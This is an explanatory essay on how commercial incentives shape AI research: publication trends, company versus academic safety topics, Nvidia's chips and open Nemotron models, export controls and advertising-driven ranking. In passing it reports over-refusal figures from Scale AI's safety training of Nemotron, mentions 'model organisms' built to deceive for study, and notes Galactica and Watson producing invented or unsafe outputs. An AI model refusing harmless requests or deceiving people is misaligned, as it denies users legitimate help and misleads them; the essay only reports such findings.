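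In drug research, universities can still identify a promising target at reasonable cost, and companies can pay for the clinical trials. Thompson told Eastwood that AI work is harder to divide this way, because new functions of a system like ChatGPT have to build on the whole existing model. He also pointed out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two. A university that can't afford to build the second model can't use this method.

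Open weights restore some of what academics lost. Google published the weights of BERT, a Transformer for analyzing text, in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives in 2021, more than three times as many as in 2019. With the weights, a researcher can examine a model's internal calculations, alter them and rerun an experiment. Reproducing the model still takes the training data and the compute. The company also chooses which models outsiders can study, which can steer their research.

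Weights reveal little about what happens when people use a model. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), only the developer can see records of conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used for later adjustments and the results of internal tests. Outsiders mostly study incidents that reach the press and a few collections of chat logs. A university with a large public computer could train a bigger model and still not know how often a commercial chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose that developers share usage data in tiers, with limited samples for academics and more for accredited auditors, and that the law protect both sides from some lawsuits.

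### Who publishes now

Universities continued to contribute the most papers through 2025, even as the yearly total rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. These figures come from *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026), which covers the AI section of arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. Academics and company researchers wrote together less often than they would have if authors had teamed up at random, though that is a demanding standard because people in any field tend to write with their colleagues. The study used a language model to label institutions, and the candidate models were right 86% to 91% of the time in a test on 100 papers.

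Counts of papers understate how much AI research companies do. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points, while its share of papers rose by only five, from 27% to 32%. Companies now employ most of the researchers, and much of what they learn stays within the companies.

### Is company research narrower?

A field that concentrates on one method may find it hard to switch when the method's flaws appear, because the alternatives have had worse tools and fewer people. Neural networks survived their unfashionable decades largely because some academics kept working on them. A company has less reason to pay for research on unfashionable methods, since it would bear the cost while its competitors shared the benefit.

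To test whether companies do work on fewer things, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, had an algorithm sort AI papers on arXiv into 557 usable topics, based on which words occurred together in the abstracts. They then calculated several measures of diversity. One of them is

D = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j d_ij,

where p_i is the share of research on topic i and d_ij is the distance between topics i and j, which is large if the two rarely appear in the same paper. D is high when research is spread evenly over topics that have little to do with one another.

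The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without. The company samples were less diverse on all nine versions of the researchers' measures. Companies favored recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of graphics chips, while academics did more work on medical imaging, epidemics, ethics and law. Companies also favored research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), which bears directly on safety.

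The evidence is weaker for individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organizations over three years, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies' research was less diverse in eight of the nine basic estimates, but only two of those differences were statistically clear. The least diverse organizations included Google and Microsoft but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, so prestige or closeness to the leading companies may matter as much as who pays the salaries. The data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

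Company money can also reach researchers who stay at universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) used acknowledgments to identify who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% of the papers credited companies, 51% credited only public or nonprofit funders, and the rest credited nobody. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that credited no funder.

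The study also reports that company-funded research is more insular and cites more recent work, but these differences are small. Company-funded papers cited one another 2 percentage points more than average, but the other two groups favored papers from their own group even more strongly. Company-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than the work cited by papers without funding (5.03 years).

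Even the citation gap is smaller than one headline result suggests. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. They got these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h recent papers have at least h citations each. It usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the division favors small groups, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest. Acknowledgments are also an imperfect guide to funding, because a paper by Google's own staff may list no funder and so count as unfunded.

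### Which safety questions do companies study?

Companies do not neglect safety research as a whole. Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, the team identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the universities did.

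The study's main criticism concerns what happens after release. The team searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Their counts give the following rates for each topic:

| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 14.8 | 5.2 |
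| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The companies wrote about factual and coding errors twice as often as the universities, and about misinformation a third as often. This fits the idea that revenue shapes research, because customers notice errors and may leave, whereas the victims of misinformation are often not customers. But the company rates are based on only 24 papers about errors and eight about misinformation. The keywords also match papers on uses of AI that have little to do with risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research under the study's own classification. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical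 schools, which could explain part of the medical gap without any commercial motive.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers work meant to prevent large-scale accidents and misuse in more detail. It sorts 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. The largest group, 39% of the papers, was about making better use of human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Another 24% were about interpretability, which means working out what a model's internal calculations mean. Robustness to unusual inputs accounted for 13%, and tests for dangerous abilities for 11%.

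Delaney and colleagues then asked what a company would gain from each approach: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or a more useful product. Human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. Three approaches had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives. These were the safety of many AI systems interacting, the design of systems that are safe from the start (for example, with mathematical proofs), and "model organisms", simple models in which researchers deliberately create a fault such as deception so that they can test remedies on it.

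This analysis of incentives rests on the authors' judgment, and they had no university papers for comparison, so everyone else may neglect the same topics that companies do. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) allows a rough check. The study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Only 19 of these were mainly about interacting systems and three about model organisms, while interpretability, alignment training and attempts to make models misbehave made up 72%. The conferences therefore had gaps similar to those at the companies. The study does not separate company authors from academics, so the companies may have led the field towards their preferred topics, or both groups may have found the same topics promising. Conference counts also miss work that companies publish only on their own websites.

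Research on real use is scarce there too. Fewer than 1% of the safety papers drew on deployed systems. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11% of them, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics, partly because the study classed most work on discrimination and privacy as ethics.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Self-selection could affect research topics as well as safety practice, because companies may hire people who already favor these topics. Delaney and colleagues note that worry about large-scale risks helped motivate the founders of DeepMind as well as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to a school of thought about threats to human survival, which they trace to writers and academics outside the companies. Someone who joins Anthropic to study interpretability gets more compute and colleagues from the company's money,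 but chose the question before arriving. A better test would compare the same researchers' topics before and after they change employers. Akcigit and colleagues cite work by Jurowetzki and others, which found that scholars' research became less novel after they moved to industry. That suggests the employer has some effect, though novelty is not the same as choice of topic.

Some safety work also requires access to a frontier model. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities unless the company gives them access, so it makes sense for companies to do much of this work. The need for access does not explain why they do so much interpretability research, which, according to Delaney and colleagues, does not need the largest models and suits universities well. Companies also have the best data on deployed systems, which makes the shortage of published research on those systems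 harder to excuse. They may well study them internally but withhold the results for fear of lawsuits or to avoid helping attackers.

Klinger and colleagues point to anecdotal evidence of more direct pressure. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two leading ethics researchers at Google, lost their jobs after the company opposed publication of a paper on the risks of large language models. One dispute cannot show how often companies discourage such work, but it may have made other employees more careful about what they propose.

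Academics also have to satisfy their funders. The most frequent funders in Gnewuch and Ruas' data were a European Union research program, a British research council and the German Research Foundation, and agencies like these often invite proposals on particular subjects. Philanthropists fund a lot of research on AI's risks, including the study by Strauss and colleagues, which came from a project on AI disclosure and was supported by three foundations. That doesn't make the study's findings wrong, but "independent" research usually has a sponsor with its own priorities.

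Moving frontier development back to universities would probably make it easier to inspect, but universities have weaknesses too. Academic careers depend on publishing, which encourages researchers to divide their work into small papers and follow whatever is new. Publishing some safety research is also risky, because details of a safeguard can help an attacker defeat it. University labs are open to students and visitors, and few could protect valuable weights from a determined government, so frontier models would probably be easier to steal there.

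### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has much stronger evidence on the effects of company funding, because researchers disclose who paid for most clinical trials and many trials are designed to answer similar questions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. It covered 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

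Its main result is a risk ratio, the probability of a favorable result with industry sponsorship divided by the probability without it. For results on whether the treatment worked, the ratio was 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.17 to 1.37. If 60% of studies without industry sponsorship favored a drug, about 76% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions, as The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* reported, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The review found no clear difference in the harms that sponsored and other studies recorded.

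Poor technique does not seem to be the reason. A journal version of the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), found that sponsored trials did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who receives the treatment. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said sponsors can influence a study in other ways. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several, including the framing of the question, the choice of results to report and "spin" in the conclusions. Companies may also mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would raise the ratio even if no one distorted anything.

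The effect seems to depend on how much control the company has. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

These findings are a reason for caution about a company's tests of its own model, even when the methods look sound. They are weaker evidence about whether company money changes the topics researchers choose, which is what the AI studies measured. An AI equivalent of the Cochrane review would compare developers' safety results with independent testers' results for the same models and risks. The testers would need enough access to do the work, and the developers would have to let them publish unfavorable results.

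## How do chip sales shape what hardware vendors build and release?

AI research can make money for a hardware vendor by helping to sell machines, even if the research earns nothing itself. The classic case is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Two of its designers had begun it as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, and IBM hired them in 1989. Deep Blue was an RS/6000 SP, a computer IBM already sold to businesses and laboratories, with 480 custom chess chips added. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. IBM advertised the win as evidence of what its computers could do, then declined a rematch and retired the machine.

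In February 2011 IBM's Watson, running on 90 IBM Power 750 servers, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* By then IBM earned more from services and software than from computers, and it used Watson's fame to sell all three, especially in medicine. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before doctors used it to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatment recommendations, although nobody showed that they had injured a patient. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. A demonstration has to impress buyers, but winning a quiz with one right answer per question was little evidence that Watson could advise a cancer doctor.

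### CUDA and the hardware lottery

Nvidia first designed its graphics chips for video games. Drawing a scene and running a neural network both take many simple calculations at once. But scientists who wanted to use the chips for other work had to write their calculations as drawing tasks until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, free software for writing general programs. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, so every tool that researchers built on it, including the code for AlexNet, made it harder to switch to a competitor.

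In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s did most calculations one after another, which suited neural networks badly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a large network to pick out cats and faces in video stills. A year later, a team led from Stanford trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

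Hooker's example of an idea that may have lost out is the capsule network, a design by Geoffrey Hinton that tracks how the parts of an object fit together. Two Google engineers found in 2019 that its calculations ran poorly on existing chips. Capsule networks might have fallen short anyway. Hooker's argument is hard to test mainly because nobody knows how well the losing ideas would have done on chips designed for them.

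CUDA helped neural networks whether or not anyone at Nvidia favored them. But after the Transformer became the dominant design, Nvidia added circuits to its 2022 chips specifically to speed up Transformers, because its customers wanted to run them. An AI design that was easier to inspect or control but needed different calculations would now start at a disadvantage, even if no company opposed it.

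### When a free model pays for itself

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Chips and AI models are complements, since nobody can run a model without chips. Suppose a free model costs F to develop and leads the world's buyers to spend an extra D on chips. If the vendor gets a share s of that spending and keeps a fraction m of each dollar after production costs, the model pays for itself when

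m × s × D > F.

In an invented example, the model costs $6 billion a year, and the vendor gets 80% of extra chip spending and keeps 60 cents of each dollar. To recover its cost, the model has to raise chip spending by $12.5 billion a year, or 5% if buyers already spend $250 billion. A small chip maker that got only 10% of the extra spending would need a 40% increase. A lab that sells no chips gets none of the extra spending and has to recover its costs in some other way, such as charging for access.

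The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. If misuse of the free model cost other people $3 billion a year, releasing it would still be profitable for the vendor. A safeguard that made people use the model less would also reduce chip sales. But the vendor has a commercial reason to prevent a disaster so large that governments would restrict AI and demand for chips would fall.

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, or an average of $5.2 billion a year, according to a financial filing described in The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia had revenue of $57 billion and kept about 73% of it after production costs. At that margin, the models would cover their cost if they added or preserved about $7 billion in sales a year, or 3% of revenue at that quarter's rate.

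Nvidia has reason to fear such losses. Chinese developers have made the most capable open-weight models and are also building alternatives to Nvidia's chips and to CUDA. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions reports that DeepSeek trained a forthcoming model entirely on Huawei chips. If the best free models run most smoothly on Huawei's chips, developers have less reason to buy Nvidia's.

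### Nemotron

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of open-weight language models. Nemotron 3 Super, from early 2026, has 120 billion parameters, and Nvidia published its training data and methods along with the weights. It is strongest on speed, producing about 442 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 278 for OpenAI's open-weight model of the same size. On an index of ten benchmarks, it scored 36, behind a similar model from Alibaba that scored 42.

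The model's design suits a company that wants to sell chips. Nvidia trained the model using a compact number format built into its Blackwell chips, so the model learned to work at the precision those chips handle fastest. But Nvidia also departed from the standard Transformer by using Mamba-2 for most of the layers. University researchers helped develop Mamba-2, which needs much less computation for long texts. A hardware vendor can therefore also try an alternative design if that design runs well on its chips.

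Other chip makers have behaved similarly. AMD has released small open models trained on its own chips, and Huawei published the weights of some of its Pangu models in 2025 to attract developers to its Ascend chips. These cases support the idea that selling chips encourages a company to give models away, although Meta and several Chinese labs, which don't sell chips, have also published weights.

In March 2026 Nvidia recruited eight AI companies to help build open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* names Mistral, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab among them. Nvidia and Mistral were to train the first model, the basis for the Nemotron 4 family, on Nvidia's DGX Cloud computing service. The other members would contribute data, tests and expertise. The arrangement makes the types of organization harder to separate, since Mistral is a dedicated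 lab and was helping a hardware vendor build a model.

On December 1, Nvidia announced that the first model in its Nemotron 4 family would arrive in early 2027. The family is meant to compete with the best open models, and one version will have a trillion parameters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). Jensen Huang, the co-founder who had led the company and championed open models, had resigned less than three weeks earlier. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. The December announcement is weak evidence that the open-model strategy comes from the business rather than from Huang, because Nvidia must have planned those products before he left. If Kress's permanent successor keeps the strategy for several years,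 that will be better evidence.

### Investments in AI developers

Nvidia also uses its profits to buy stakes in the companies that use its chips. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The eventual investment, announced in February 2026, was $30 billion. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which at the same time committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, to run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also invested in Mistral, Perplexity and other members of its coalition.

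These deals can cost Nvidia less than they appear to. Suppose a vendor with the invented margin of 60% invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the vendor's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make, so the vendor gets $10 billion worth of shares for a net $4 billion. But if the lab would have bought the chips anyway, the shares cost the vendor the full $10 billion.

Such investments let labs buy compute sooner than their own revenue would allow, which probably speeds up work on frontier models. They also increase Nvidia's risk if AI spending falls, because its sales would drop and its shares in customers would lose value. There is less evidence that the investments give Nvidia influence over safety decisions, though a lab that needs scarce chips may hesitate to offend its supplier.

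### What Nvidia's risk policy requires

Nvidia was not developing frontier models as of August 2025, according to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the company's safety framework. The paper defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence, so a model that only equaled the best would not count. Nvidia uses "frontier" more loosely in its marketing, where it credits Nemotron 3 Ultra with "frontier-level intelligence".

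The framework gives each model a score from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three decides how much oversight it gets. For a level 3 model, engineers record the safeguards and test results, and someone reviews them periodically. A level 4 model needs a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval. At level 5, which covers frontier models and agents that act without a user's approval, an independent committee must approve the assessment. This committee can be inside the company, since the example given is Nvidia's own AI ethics committee.

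In the detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard as

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Higher numbers mean more danger, so a hazard that is hard to detect gets a higher detectability score. The maximum is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. In an example about disinformation, Simkin and colleagues reduce the score from 49 to 5 by blocking harmful prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model and adding hidden watermarks. The published scales cannot produce 49, because the highest possible score after 64 is 48, so the example illustrates the method and does not report a real assessment. More seriously, someone who downloads the weights can leave out the prompt filter and the speed limit.

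Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia promises to restrict the weights to essential staff at first, and to limit retraining without safeguards in its own software. It promises to test models before release and gives its risk teams authority to intervene in launch decisions. But the policy sets no risk score above which Nvidia would refuse to publish a model. Its main list of frontier hazards includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and discrimination, but not loss of control. The last resort is to withdraw or delete a model, which would not affect copies already downloaded.

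The policy predates the Nemotron 3 models and the coalition. Nvidia's newer work on risk is mostly for its customers. In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance for businesses that use open-weight models, and in December Nvidia added a set of tests called Model Risk Bench. Both can help a bank or hospital, but they don't commit Nvidia to withhold anything.

Experiments by Scale AI, a data company that works with Nvidia, suggest that the models' safeguards could be improved. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes further training of two Nemotron 3.5 models. On a test of 500 dangerous requests, one model's risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3 when it reasoned before answering, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 12.5%. Training that used about $186 of computing raised the other model's refusal rate from 8% to 59% on requests to profile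 people by traits such as religion or national origin. Scale AI designed both tests and sells data for this kind of training, so it had an interest in showing a large improvement. Still, if the fix works, cost is a poor explanation for leaving it out of the original release.

### The spread of open models

Nvidia argues for open weights partly on security grounds. In July 2026 it formed an alliance to promote open AI for cyber defense (Saran, *Nvidia pushes ahead with security alliance for AI openness*, 2026). Defenders can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on a closed network without sending secrets to another company. The same month, Nvidia and Microsoft led a wider call for open-weight models (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026). Open models also make customers less dependent on a few labs, which reduces one form of concentrated power.

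But attackers get the same advantages. Nemotron 3 Super's license ends a user's rights if they remove the safety guardrails without replacing them. This may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but it will do little to deter a criminal who hides the model on a private machine.

How much risk a release adds depends on what people could already download. Nemotron 3 Super was less capable than an available Alibaba model of about the same size, so its weights probably gave attackers little new. Its published data and methods may matter more, because they help others build their own models. If a future Nemotron becomes the most capable open model, Nvidia could no longer argue that attackers already have something equally good.

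### Dependence on a few suppliers

Dependence on a few hardware companies also creates a supply risk, separate from any risk posed by the vendors' own models. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided around 60% of the world's AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's chips making up much of the rest. Nearly all the leading designs, including Google's, depend on one manufacturer, TSMC, whose most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits. A war or a major earthquake in Taiwan could therefore halt most of the supply of new AI chips, whichever company designed them.

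When chips are scarce, Nvidia's decisions about whom to supply affect which developers can compete. This gives Nvidia some power over AI, even though its own models are not the most capable. It is also easier for governments to regulate access to compute when they have only a few companies to supervise, and American export controls rely on this.

### The argument over export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia argues that China will obtain chips anyway, so a ban gives Huawei customers and money. In its view, Chinese developers then write their software for Huawei's chips, and the United States loses sales and influence over the technology.

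Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei can't yet make enough chips of comparable quality, partly because China can't buy ASML's best machines, so each Nvidia chip that reaches a Chinese lab adds compute it would otherwise lack. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has campaigned for strict controls, even though Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic.

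Both companies have a commercial interest in their position, since Nvidia loses sales in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. Their factual claims could both be true, because export controls can hold Chinese labs back for several years while encouraging China to build a stronger chip industry. The disagreement then depends largely on timing. A temporary delay is worth a lot if the next few years will decide who leads in AI, or whether the most dangerous systems arrive before good safeguards do. It is worth less if the contest lasts for decades, and Huawei's growth then matters more.

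In 2026, the United States eased one restriction on chip exports and affirmed another. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began judging each application separately, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May, the bureau confirmed that exporters also need a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese lab could still rent chips in a data center that someone else owned.

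A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts such rentals. The Bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than the one DeepSeek used to train its V3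 model, which had 2,048 chips of similar speed.

The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. Operators whose data centers already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

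The same rule formally removed an export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. That category had never covered published weights. The government thus tightened control over the chips Nvidia sells while still letting the company publish its models for free.

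## What does advertising revenue do to AI research and products?

The daily advertising revenue of a free service such as Facebook or YouTube is roughly

R = U × T × A × P,

where U is the number of people who use the service that day, T is the average number of hours they spend on it, A is the number of ads they see per hour, and P is the average price of an ad. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion people spend half an hour a day on a service, see 30 ads an hour and bring in one cent per ad. The company earns $150 million a day, or about $55 billion a year. Keeping people there 1% longer would add some $550 million a year, enough to pay for a large research team.

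Each term can become a target for the product's designers or for the training of an AI model:

| Term | What designers can change | What a model can learn to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Users (U) | Notifications, suggested friends | Which message will bring someone back |
| Time (T) | Autoplay, endless feeds | How long someone will watch a video |
| Ads per hour (A) | The number and position of ad slots | How many ads someone will tolerate |
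| Price (P) | How precisely advertisers can choose their audience | Whether someone will click or buy |

The targets conflict because too many ads drive people away. Services balance them differently. Someone who searches Google for a plumber wants to leave the page quickly, and advertisers pay a lot for that click, so search revenue depends mostly on the price of each click. People open Facebook or YouTube partly to pass the time, so revenue there depends more on how long they stay. A chatbot can find a plumber or keep someone company, so its owner could pursue either target.

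### Ranking for clicks and time

A ranking system decides which posts or videos each person sees first. It typically predicts how likely the person is to react in various ways, then calculates

score = Σ_k w_k p_k,

where p_k is the predicted probability of reaction k and w_k is the number of points the company gives that reaction. In 2018 Facebook changed its points to encourage conversation. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like was worth one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment 30. Facebook's own researchers warned that this rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract comments. By late 2020 the company had cut the value of the "angry" emoji to zero.

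YouTube, which Google owns, switched its main target from views to watch time in 2012 because counting views had rewarded misleading titles. Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described the resulting system in 2016. One neural network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second ranked them. The engineers trained the second network to distinguish clicked videos from ignored ones, weighting each click by the time the person then spent watching. If people click k of the N videos they see and watch the i-th clicked video for time t_i, the network learns odds of about Σ t_i / (N − k). Since k is small compared with N, this is close to the average watch time per video shown.

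Such systems gave both companies reasons to study recommendation and advertising, two topics that Klinger and colleagues found company researchers favored. In 2019, recommendation models accounted for most of the computing power Facebook used to run AI models. Google also had a commercial reason to study language, because better language processing lets a search engine show more relevant results and ads. Work to increase engagement also helped pay for Meta's language models. Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that Meta had ordered many Nvidia chips to improve recommendations for Reels, its short-video service, and had doubled the order in case something else came along.

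It is harder to show that this kind of ranking harms people. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent much less time (T) on the platforms, but that their political attitudes hardly changed over three months, with no detectable effect on polarization.

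### Research with no product attached

Advertising profits also let Google and Meta fund research that was unlikely to help them sell ads. Google has paid for quantum computers and, through DeepMind, for AlphaFold. Meta's researchers built Cicero, which played the negotiation game *Diplomacy* better than most of its human opponents. In 2022 they also published predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins. AT&T supported Bell Labs in much the same way with telephone revenue.

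A company can afford long research projects if its main business earns far more than it needs and outside shareholders can't demand the surplus. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other investors can't force him to end such projects, but he can still end them himself. In 2023 Meta broke up its protein team during a round of layoffs, and several members founded a company to continue the work. Academic grants are much smaller but usually run for a fixed term.

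### Why did Google wait to release a chatbot?

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because part of the new profit replaces profit the monopolist already had. Economists call this the replacement effect. If a product would earn N and take L from the incumbent's existing business, the newcomer gains N and the incumbent gains N − L.

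Suppose any company that releases a chatbot can expect to earn $10 billion from it and suffer $5 billion of damage from its mistakes. A search company that releases one would also lose $6 billion in advertising profit. A newcomer would therefore gain $5 billion, while the search company would lose $1 billion. But once a competitor has released a chatbot, the search company will lose much of the $6 billion whether or not it releases its own, so it should follow quickly.

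Google's timing fits this pattern. It described a capable chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not let the public try LaMDA until August 2022, and then only in small groups. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later. Microsoft had little to lose because its search engine, Bing, had a small market share, and it added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023.

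Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave another reason in December 2022, when he told staff that mistakes would hurt Google more than a small startup because people trusted its search results. That worry had some basis. When Google's first advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Meta, which had no search business to protect, released a public chatbot in August 2022 and Galactica, a model for scientific writing, that November. It took down Galactica's demonstration after three days because the model invented scientific claims. Cost also mattered to Google. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

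Caution alone doesn't explain why Google moved so fast after ChatGPT came out, when Google's own chatbot still made mistakes. However, the public was by then used to chatbots that made things up, so Google could expect less damage from releasing another. The replacement effect probably contributed to the delay, but the dates can't show how much.

If Google feared losing search revenue, that has not happened yet. Revenue from search and related services was about 60% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2022. Google also sells ads beside AI answers. It extended advertising to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026).

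### Meta and open weights

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its AI research lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who insisted on publishing. The lab gave away PyTorch, which became the most popular software for building neural networks. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. That July it released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

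Zuckerberg explained Meta's policy of giving models away in July 2024, when it released a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Meta did not sell access to its models, so it lost no sales by giving them away, and he expected outside developers to improve the tools Meta used. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones. A chip maker has a similar reason to give models away, except that Meta's models complement its apps instead of chips.

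Meta moved from arguing for open weights in general to deciding model by model after Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. It paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, citing new safety concerns. In November LeCun announced that he planned to leave. When the new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Meta kept the weights private but said it hoped to publish those of later versions.

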